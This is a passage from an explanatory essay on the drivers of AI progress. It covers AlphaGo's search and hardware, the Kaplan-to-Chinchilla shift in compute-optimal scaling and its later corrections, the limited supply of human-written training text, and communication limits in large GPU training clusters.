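|---|---|
| Search with playouts, neither network | 1,457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with value network | 1,655 |
| Search with value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Search with policy and value networks | 2,177 |
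| Search with policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Search with both networks and playouts | 2,890 |

Search added much more strength once the program had learned both which moves to explore and how to judge the resulting positions. Search without the networks and the policy network without search were about equally strong, but combining them with the value network made the program almost 1,400 points stronger than either. Better scoring explains only part of this gain. Removing the value network weakened the program by 474 points, while removing the policy network weakened it by 813, even though a simpler move predictor took its place.

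In 2017 DeepMind went further with AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and no playouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes a single network that started from random play and both suggested moves and predicted the winner. For every move of its practice games, the program ran a search guided by the network, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then adjusted the network to agree more closely with the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network made the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeated.

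After 40 days of training, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui with the help of search and 176 graphics processors (GPUs). With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Search therefore added 2,130 points to a network that was already at professional level. (Developers of language models later made a similar purchase when they spent inference compute on longer reasoning.)

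### Whether AlphaGo won through hardware

AlphaGo also used far more compute than earlier programs, which could be the real reason for its success. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it had roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. They also find that, among Go programs since 1990, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 246 rating points, almost the same as in chess. Taken literally, this would mean that more compute had improved Go programs all along.

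The data don't support that reading. Compute accounts for only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, and the period includes the arrival of both Monte Carlo search and neural networks, so the 246 points reflect both better methods and faster machines. The measurements are also rough, since the paper puts the growth in compute used for Go at about a hundred billion-fold in one place and 390 million-fold in another.

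Changing only the hardware is a cleaner test. When Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo 280 GPUs instead of 8, and 40 times as many ordinary processors, its rating rose from 2,890 to 3,168. That is about 180 points for each tenfold increase in hardware, a respectable return but far too small to explain the jump over earlier programs. The version without networks could not use the GPUs, so the table's comparison is somewhat unfair to it. But even with one GPU and only two seconds per move, the full AlphaGo was rated 2,181. That was more than 700 points above the version without networks and about 250 above Crazy Stone, both of which had five seconds per move.

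AlphaGo Zero is even stronger evidence. It played on four of Google's specialised AI chips and had a rating 1,446 points higher than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which used 48.

The objection is more convincing for training. DeepMind used 50 GPUs for a week to train the first AlphaGo's value network. In its first three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds per move. At 150 moves per game, that is about nine years of playing time, which DeepMind compressed by running many games at once. DeepMind needed a great deal of compute before the match to get these results, which earlier Go programmers could not have obtained just by buying a faster computer for the match. Some of the compute used in training saved compute later. One evaluation by the first AlphaGo's value network was nearly as accurate as playouts guided by a strong policy network, and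 it used 15,000 times less computation.

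## Bigger models trained on too little text, 2020 to 2022

With a fixed training budget, developers of language models can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. From 2020 to 2022, leading developers put nearly all their extra compute into larger models, which improved performance much less than the same compute could have.

### The allocation rule of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training text, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". In their experiments, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times as much compute should therefore make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as much text. Larger models learned more from each token, so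 it was more efficient to train a very large model and stop early than to train a small one until it stopped improving.

OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared a few months later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight versions of it, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Other developers then built larger models but trained them on almost the same amount of text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The last row of the table is DeepMind's Chinchilla, which did not follow this pattern.

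| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

Developers used even less text than the 2020 rule recommended. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained Megatron-Turing NLG with about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. For that much compute, the rule called for about 390 billion tokens, but they used 270 billion.

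The larger models did improve on their predecessors. Gopher set records on most of the 152 tasks DeepMind tried, though its size helped less in logic and mathematics. Megatron-Turing NLG also set records, but some of its gains over GPT-3 were small. It scored 76.6% at predicting the last word of a passage, compared with GPT-3's 76.2%, and 82.0% on questions about everyday physics, compared with 81.0%. The gain was much larger on a set of yes-or-no questions, from 60.5% to 78.2%.

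### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the best division of compute between model size and training text again, using more than 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They first trained models of each size on four different amounts of text and found that the size with the lowest loss grew as compute to the power 0.50. They also set nine fixed compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each one. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text. The best sizes across the nine budgets gave an exponent of 0.49. Fitting the scaling-law formula to the final losses gave 0.46.

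All three methods implied that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should multiply each by about 3.2. With Gopher's compute, the best model would have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. A model of Gopher's size would have been the right choice only with about 17 times as much compute and roughly 6 trillion tokens.

DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text. By DeepMind's count, the two models used the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla also averaged 65.1% on 62 BIG-bench tasks, against Gopher's 54.4%, and scored 82.3% on a hard reading comprehension test, against Gopher's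 71.6%. It did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, and tied with it on questions about everyday physics.

Chinchilla also matched or beat Megatron-Turing NLG on nearly every test the two had in common, with about a third less training compute. Because it was much smaller, it cost far less to run.

The comparison with Gopher has some weaknesses. Chinchilla was trained on more text, which was more likely to include some of the test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on tests of text prediction than on MMLU and BIG-bench. They had also changed the mix of text, the tokenizer and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and the new optimiser improved results by itself. The comparison also involved only two large training runs. But Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted the result from smaller experiments,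 so luck or an incidental change is less likely to explain most of the gain.

### What the missing text cost

With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, Gopher's predicted loss is the sum of the floor, the loss from its limited size and the loss from too little text:

1.69 + 406.4/(280 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(300 billion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Gopher's shortage of training text accounts for five times as much avoidable loss as its limited size. Making the model 1% larger would have lowered its loss by about 0.0002, and training it on 1% more text would have lowered it by about 0.0007. Either change would have added 1% to the compute, so adding text would have reduced loss about four times as much for the same compute.

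The same formula gave Chinchilla a loss of 1.937. An infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have no loss from limited size, but it would still have the full 0.25 from too little text, giving it a slightly worse total of 1.941. On these figures, no amount of spending on parameters alone could have matched Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained with Gopher's budget.

This striking conclusion depends on constants that turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart by reading their positions and colours, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The reported margin of error was also implausible, since such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had averaged the errors when it should have added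 them up, which made the program stop too early. The paper had also rounded the exponent for text from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to inflate the loss from too little text by about 13%. The refit gives

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The next table applies both sets of constants to the same models. GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG used different training text from DeepMind's models, so their rows compare ways of dividing compute and are not estimates of those models' actual losses.

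| Model | Loss with the 2022 constants | Loss with the 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 1.991 | 1.995 |
| Infinitely large model, 300 billion tokens | 1.941 | 1.949 |
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |

With the refit, the predicted loss of an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens is about 0.025 lower than Chinchilla's. It is slightly lower even with the original constants before rounding, at 1.914 against 1.921. So a large enough model trained on that much text could have matched Chinchilla after all, though very wastefully. By the refit, it would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters, around 31 times as many as Chinchilla, and nearly seven times as much training compute.

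The refit also reduces the estimated waste. Megatron-Turing NLG's division of compute between model size and training text takes 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3's, and Chinchilla's takes 1.9 times as much. With the 2022 constants, Megatron-Turing NLG's division brings less than a fifth of the improvement over GPT-3's that Chinchilla's does. With the refit, it brings about two-fifths, which is still a smaller improvement for more compute.

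The corrected constants, however, strengthen the practical advice. The faulty ones implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and the 20 that DeepMind used. The corrected ones imply about 20. They also predict that, at Chinchilla's size, adding 1% more parameters lowers the loss by almost exactly as much as adding 1% more text, as it should when compute is divided correctly between the two.

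### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. The 2020 study had used one long schedule for all its models. When it measured a model's loss partway through training, the learning rate had not finished falling, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point.

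Two studies from 2024 found that this mattered little and that the main problem was how the 2020 study counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings, the parameters that convert tokens into numbers the model can process, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Embeddings can be more than half of a small model's parameters, but they are a negligible share of a large model's.

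*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) shows how leaving out embeddings distorts the trend. By its formula, a model with 10 million parameters outside its embeddings has about 20 million in total, and one with a billion has about 1.05 billion. Between the two, the count without embeddings grows 100-fold, but the total grows only about 52-fold. This makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song applied the 2020 study's counting method and range of model sizes to Chinchilla's scaling law, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters included and 0.74 without the embeddings.

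Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took a more experimental approach, with more than 900 training runs. They first imitated the 2020 set-up and got an exponent of 0.84 on one collection of web text. (The 2020 data had given 0.88 before a correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each training step.) Then they removed the problems one at a time:

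- Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71. Leaving it out had understated the compute by about 10% for larger models and 90% for the smallest.
- Shortening the warm-up lowered it to 0.60. The original warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total, so those models needed extra text just to get past it.
- Matching the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run, the change that Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, lowered it only to 0.57.
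- Choosing the batch size and other optimiser settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with a learning rate that stayed constant after the warm-up.

The counting error and the long warm-up affected small models most, and the 2020 study had no models above 1.5 billion parameters. These two problems tilted the trend line only slightly within that range, but developers extended the line to models more than 300 times as large. When compute grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.73 makes the model 155 times as large, while 0.50 makes it 32 times as large. The losses in the 2020 study followed smooth curves, so developers could not tell from the curves that the division of compute between model size and text was wrong.

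### Smaller models and still more text

The rule that replaced it was to increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the original analysis with various changes to its data and confirmed the rule. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, which is only part of a model's total cost.

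Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so total use takes more compute than training once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A developer who expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more text. The refitted formula implies that a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion training tokens. It would take 30% more compute to train but half as much to run, and the compute saved would make up for the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

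Meta applied this reasoning in *LLaMA* (2023), which reports that a 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues calculated that developers expecting around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra text at such high ratios. The estimate for a half-size Chinchilla may therefore be somewhat optimistic.

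Asking a model the same question many times and keeping a correct answer makes small models even more attractive, because they can make more attempts on the same budget. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) included the computation used for these attempts and found that the best choice shifted to much smaller models trained on far more text. The researchers confirmed the advantage by training such models, but all of them had fewer than a billion parameters, so the paper's forecasts for large budgets rely on the same kind of extrapolation that went wrong in 2020.

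Developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, especially for small models. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a current median of 1,040 for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, counting only those that use all their parameters for every token and whose developers report the figures. Large models have stayed closer to 20. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had about 39 tokens per parameter in 2024, according to data from Epoch AI. Even so, Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, 52 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. As Lovelace and colleagues point out, the Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new to the model. The stock of human-written text is finite.

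## The limited supply of human-written text

Under the Chinchilla rule, training text should double when compute quadruples. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year and web text grows 3% a year. If both rates hold for five years, compute will grow about a thousandfold and the text needed under the rule will grow 32-fold, while web text will grow by 16%.

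### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) is the best-known forecast of when developers will run out of human-written text. It uses Google's index as a stand-in for the public web and estimates that the index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the estimate to 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

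Much of this text adds little to a model's performance. Epoch AI judged from earlier filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without a significant loss of performance. It then multiplied the total by up to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Its estimate of the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If repetition multiplies the stock by three to five, the amount of distinct, usable text is only about 60 to 100 trillion tokens.

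To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues collected the dataset sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The datasets grew by 2.4 times a year, and the largest had reached around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, a developer would need 300 trillion tokens just under four years later. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this trend with a projection based on how much compute developers were likely to afford. The combined projection has a single training run using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute used to train Llama 3.1. Developers who train smaller models on extra text would use up the stock about a year sooner.

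In the first version of the forecast, which was later revised, high-quality text was to run out in 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that developers had since found ways to make better use of the text they had, including training on it several times. Faster growth of the web would make little difference, because demand was growing by 140% a year and the highest web growth that Villalobos and colleagues considered was 10%.

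Adding non-public text from social media posts and private messages could raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and training on that text would seriously violate its writers' privacy. Developers could also pay people to write. By the study's arithmetic, ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

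### What repetition is worth

A developer without new text can train on the old text again. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for what the extra passes are worth, which Lovelace and colleagues give as

D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of passes over them after the first. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. D_eff is the amount of new text that would have the same effect as all the passes combined, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. The table uses 15 for R*.

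| Passes over the same text | Equivalent passes over new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 |

The first few repeats of training text are nearly as good as new text. Going from four passes to forty takes ten times as much compute but gives only four times as much effective text, and further passes add almost nothing. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent for text, four passes remove about 38% of the loss that comes from having too little text, and unlimited passes would remove 64%.

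In this formula, another pass over the same text can be useless but never harmful, whereas extra passes can make real models worse. When Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, its loss on new text fell at first and then rose, because the model had begun to memorise its training text. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues knew of such cases and left most of them out when fitting the formula.

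In 2026 Lovelace and colleagues added the missing effect. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens for up to 16 passes. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs with a single pass, then used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new. The real losses were higher than predicted, and the gap grew faster than the number of repeats. The simplest version of their correction is

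L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

The third term counts repeated text as fully useful. The last term is a penalty for memorisation, with P as a fitted constant. The penalty is five times as large for sixteen passes as for four, because R is 15 instead of 3, and it doubles when the model is twice as large. The benefit of each further pass shrinks while the penalty keeps growing, so the loss eventually rises. In a fuller version with four fitted constants, the penalty grows more than proportionally with both repetition and model size.

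The correction changes how large a model a developer should train and how many passes it should make over the data. Lovelace and colleagues used each law to choose a model for 250 million distinct tokens and 5 × 10^18 FLOP, then trained those models. The plain Chinchilla law yielded 280 million parameters and 12 passes, and the model had a perplexity of 25.31. The 2023 law yielded 500 million parameters and seven passes, for a perplexity of 23.91. The new law yielded 700 million parameters and five passes, and its model had the best perplexity, 22.90.

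### Getting more out of the same text

These penalties depend on how developers train their models. Weight decay, a standard defence against memorisation, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Developers commonly use a strength of 0.1, a value that OpenAI chose for GPT-3 when new text was plentiful. Lovelace and colleagues found that a strength of 1.0 cut their penalty by about 70%.

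Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even with the best number of passes for each. A weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, worked best for both. When they tuned each size separately, larger models always did better, and the fitted trend approached a loss of 3.43 as the model grew without limit.

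They then trained ensembles of several models on the same text, with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and averaged the models' predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat 3.43, the projected limit for any single model. With better settings for the individual models, the projected limit for a very large ensemble was 3.27. Ensembles may do better because each model learns only some of the patterns that help predict the text, and different models learn different ones.

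Kim and colleagues estimate that using larger models and larger ensembles together could achieve with 200 million tokens what the ordinary recipe would achieve with 5.17 times as much text. If the need for text doubles every year, that saving would offset about 2.4 years of growth. But the 5.17 figure compares two limits that nobody can reach, since the better recipe assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. They did keep some of the gain in a practical form by training a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, which preserved 83% of the ensemble's advantage. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a standard run that used all 73 billion.

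Two papers from October 2026 build on this work. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that, with 100 million distinct tokens, the best loss predicted by Lovelace and colleagues' law stops falling at around 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and then rises. A developer following the law would therefore pay more for a worse model. Baron and colleagues attributed this to the training recipe, which kept settings such as weight decay the same for every model size and left out ensembles. They searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of amount of text, model size and number of passes, fitted formulas to the results and used them to choose settings for larger runs. Their recipe reached a loss of 3.27 with 10^19 FLOP and less than 3.20 with ten times as much, while the older recipe never got below 3.35. Extra compute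 was therefore still lowering the loss on a fixed amount of text.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that models can benefit from more passes over the same text when trained with smaller batches. Smaller batches make each parameter update noisier, which seems to hinder memorisation. On 1 billion distinct tokens, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 3.12 to 2.98 and raised the number of useful passes from 8 to 20. Cutting the text into different sequences on each pass, along with changes to the embeddings, raised that number to 32. The choice of weight decay mattered much less with small batches, so the gains from reducing batch size and tuning weight decay probably overlap.

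Small batches are slow, however. Each adjustment has to wait for the previous one, so a developer cannot buy more chips to do them all at once. Min's formula implies that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion distinct tokens might need more than 20 years to reach its best result. A developer with a deadline would have to use larger batches and accept a higher loss.

These experiments were all tiny, using between 25 million and 6 billion distinct tokens, and the main results come from 100 million to 1 billion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on at least 15,000 times as much text as the main experiments used. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless extends the October paper's formula to 5 trillion tokens. At 10^29 FLOP, the formula gives an ensemble with nearly two quadrillion parameters in total, about 7,000 times as many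 as the Chinchilla rule gives. The largest single model used to fit the formula had 398 million parameters. Developers went wrong when they extended the 2020 scaling law 300-fold, and this extrapolation is thousands of times longer.

### Text written by models

Language models can also produce text themselves. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's systems were generating about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

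The best-known objection is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, the output becomes more uniform and less realistic. Rare material is lost first. If a fact appears once in every million tokens of human text, a model that has learned this frequency perfectly still has a 37% chance of omitting the fact when it writes a million tokens. If it does, a new model trained only on that text cannot recover the fact, and every further generation loses more.

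The argument depends on model-written text replacing human text. If the developer keeps the original documents in the training set, every generation still trains on the rare fact. Villalobos and colleagues cite four studies, one of them by Shumailov's own group, in which mixing the two kinds of text reduced the problem somewhat. Developers have no reason to discard their human text, so collapse is a weak argument that pretraining must fail. A stronger worry is that generated text may add little to what the model has already learned.

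The limited supply of human-written text matters less for tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, than for ordinary prose, which has no such test. A developer can run tests on the programs a model writes and keep the ones that pass as training data. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games in much the same way, because the rules of Go determine who won.

Developers can partly get around the limited supply of human-written text by having a model rephrase existing documents, such as by turning an encyclopedia article into questions and answers. The facts still come from a human author, so rephrasing is closer to repeating data than to adding new data, but the varied wording should make the text harder to memorise. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that the leading laboratories obviously use synthetic data widely. They did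 not test whether synthetic data can extend a stock of text without harming the model, which they call a crucial question.

At least one large developer has pretrained a model without any text from other AI models. Microsoft AI (2026) wanted MAI-Base-1, which uses about 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, to learn from human knowledge rather than imitate existing systems.

A more radical idea is to begin training on artificial sequences that are not language, such as nested brackets or patterns from a simulated grid of cells, in the hope that a model will learn about structure before it uses up any scarce text. Earlier studies reported gains from this, and Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, reproduced one of them, a 5.4% reduction in perplexity. The gain disappeared when they gave both models better starting values. With 100 million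 tokens of real text and a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP, repeating the real text produced a lower loss than any of the artificial sequences. When they added the artificial stage on top of the ordinary budget, it helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text but not with 1 billion. The models also forgot what they had learned from the artificial sequences once training on language began. These results count against this use of artificial data, but they provide little evidence about rephrased text, which Stern and colleagues did not test.

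### Choosing better text

Villalobos and colleagues thought selecting text more carefully was one of the less promising answers, because the gains they knew of were modest. Patel and Han found much larger gains, though they measured savings in compute, not text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

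Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, while replacing the 2019 model recipe with the 2025 one had the same effect as using only 3.7 times as much. The two improvements were largely independent, and adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. The 2019 collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were drawing on the whole web and training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

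The two gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below the roughly threefold annual gain from better methods that Ord cites. The small scale of the experiment may explain part of the difference, because a test with small models doesn't measure benefits that appear only in large training runs. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design made very large runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

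The figure for text could also be smaller for larger models. Bad pages take up capacity that a small model needs for learning from good ones, but a large model has enough capacity to learn from the good pages anyway. Microsoft AI reports that in its own tests, the apparent benefit of a new dataset often fades as compute increases.

Selecting training text more carefully can make the shortage worse. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment in which the best results came from keeping only about 10% of the original web text. A developer who filters that strictly has to repeat the remaining text many more times, and so reaches the limits on repetition much earlier. Patel and Han therefore expect the largest models to do better when trained on more text of lower average quality.

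### How close developers are to the limit

If datasets had kept growing by 2.4 times a year after Llama 3.1, the largest would hold about 90 trillion tokens in 2026. The published sizes are much smaller. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens for the main training run of MAI-Base-1 and another 3.55 trillion in later phases. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that the open-source project Marin began a recent run with 152 public datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens, then removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates.

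We can't tell from either figure how much data the largest models used. The main run of MAI-Base-1 took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, a sixth as much as Llama 3.1, and the leading companies generally keep their dataset sizes secret. Patel and Han mention hundreds of trillions of tokens in passing. A dataset that large would be comparable to the entire effective stock, so it would have to contain a lot of repeated, generated or non-public text.

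Thirty trillion tokens is a tenth of the effective stock, but between about a third and a half of the 60 to 100 trillion tokens that remain if repeated use of the same text isn't counted. A developer using that many could roughly double or triple its supply of distinct web text before having to rely on the other methods.

The data wall has therefore moved, but developers have not yet shown that they can avoid it. The clearest breakdowns from a lack of text are still those researchers produced deliberately by restricting small models to a few hundred million tokens. Raschka reads OpenAI's published losses as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, so a shortage of text is unlikely to have stopped progress there by late 2026. The losses don't show whether new text, repetition, synthetic data or better selection kept it going.

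Human-written text is already in short supply in some fields. Lovelace and colleagues note that collections of mathematics, code and text in less widely written languages are often far smaller than developers have the compute to use. Developers can generate more examples of mathematics and code and check them automatically, but they have no comparable way to check what a model writes in a language with few written sources.

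## Network and latency limits on large training clusters

Developers can't train a leading model on one chip. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 would take one H100 about 1,200 years. The model also wouldn't fit in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, because its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips. These chips constantly exchange results, and as a cluster grows, they can spend more of their time waiting for data from one another.

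### Four ways to divide the work

In each training step, the chips process one batch of text and calculate the gradient, which is the set of changes to every parameter that would reduce the model's errors. The next step needs the updated parameters, so a delay on one chip soon delays all the others.

In data parallelism, each chip has a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then add up their gradients, which requires each chip to receive about two numbers per parameter. Since a large model doesn't fit on one chip, many developers use a sharded version, in which each chip stores only a fraction of the parameters and fetches the rest from other chips as it reaches each layer.

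Tensor parallelism splits each layer's calculation across chips. Each chip computes partial sums from its slice of the parameters, and the chips must combine these sums before the next layer can begin. Because this happens in every layer, the method works best among chips in the same server (or node), where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. Each chip sends the next one only the output of its own layers, which is relatively little data. But if the whole batch moved through together, only one chip would be working at a time. Developers therefore cut the batch into pieces that follow one another. With p stages and m pieces, the share of time that chips still spend idle is

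(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

With eight stages, idle time is 47% of the total when there are eight pieces and 18% when there are 32. Newer schedules fill the gaps with calculations that can wait, and can in principle eliminate the idle time.

Expert parallelism suits models that use only some of their parameters for each token. It places alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, on different chips and sends each token's data to the chip with the expert that will process it.

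Very large training runs need several of these methods at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that splitting the work along several dimensions moves less data than splitting it very finely along one.

How long an exchange takes depends on bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives. Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, gives the standard formula for adding up gradients:

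T = 2 × (n − 1)/n × M/B + 2 × (n − 1) × t

Suppose the chips in a training cluster combine their results by passing 100 megabytes of data around a ring, over links that carry 50 gigabytes per second and add 5 microseconds of latency to each message. With 128 chips, moving the data takes 4 milliseconds and latency adds 1.3. With 2,048 chips, moving the data still takes 4 milliseconds, but latency adds 20. Chips can avoid most of this growth by combining their results in a branching tree, but in 2024 Nvidia's standard software offered only the ring for the exchanges that sharded data parallelism relies on.

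### Measured losses at up to 2,048 chips

These delays lower hardware utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful training work. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, measured utilisation on H100 clusters at Meta. Gopalan and Ali (2026), in *When Scaling Fails*, studied network effects on several production-scale clusters. The table gives each study's speed-up from 16 times as much hardware.

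| Experiment | Hardware | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues, same work per chip | 128 to 2,048 chips | 10 times |
| Fernandez and colleagues, same total batch | 16 to 256 chips | Less than 6 times |
| Gopalan and Ali | 4 to 64 servers | 8 times |
| Gopalan and Ali, with early finishers held back | 4 to 64 servers | 9 times |

In the experiment that kept the work per chip constant, Fernandez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using only sharded data parallelism. On smaller clusters, the chips could fetch the parameters for the next layer while calculating the current one, which hid most of the delay. Above 128 chips, the fetching took longer than the calculating. At 2,048 chips, throughput per chip was 37% lower than at 128, but power per chip was only 6% lower, because a waiting chip uses nearly as much electricity as a working one. The larger cluster therefore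 did about 10 times as much work (16 × 0.63) with about 15 times as much power (16 × 0.94), so it did a third less work per unit of energy. On average, each of the 1,920 added chips contributed about 60% as much as each of the first 128.

Most of this loss was avoidable. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 chips raised throughput by 53%, bringing each chip back to about 96% of its speed in the 128-chip cluster. This comparison slightly overstates the large cluster's efficiency, because tensor parallelism also helped at 256 chips and might have helped at 128. Still, it suggests that developers whose returns to extra chips collapse should first try dividing the work differently.

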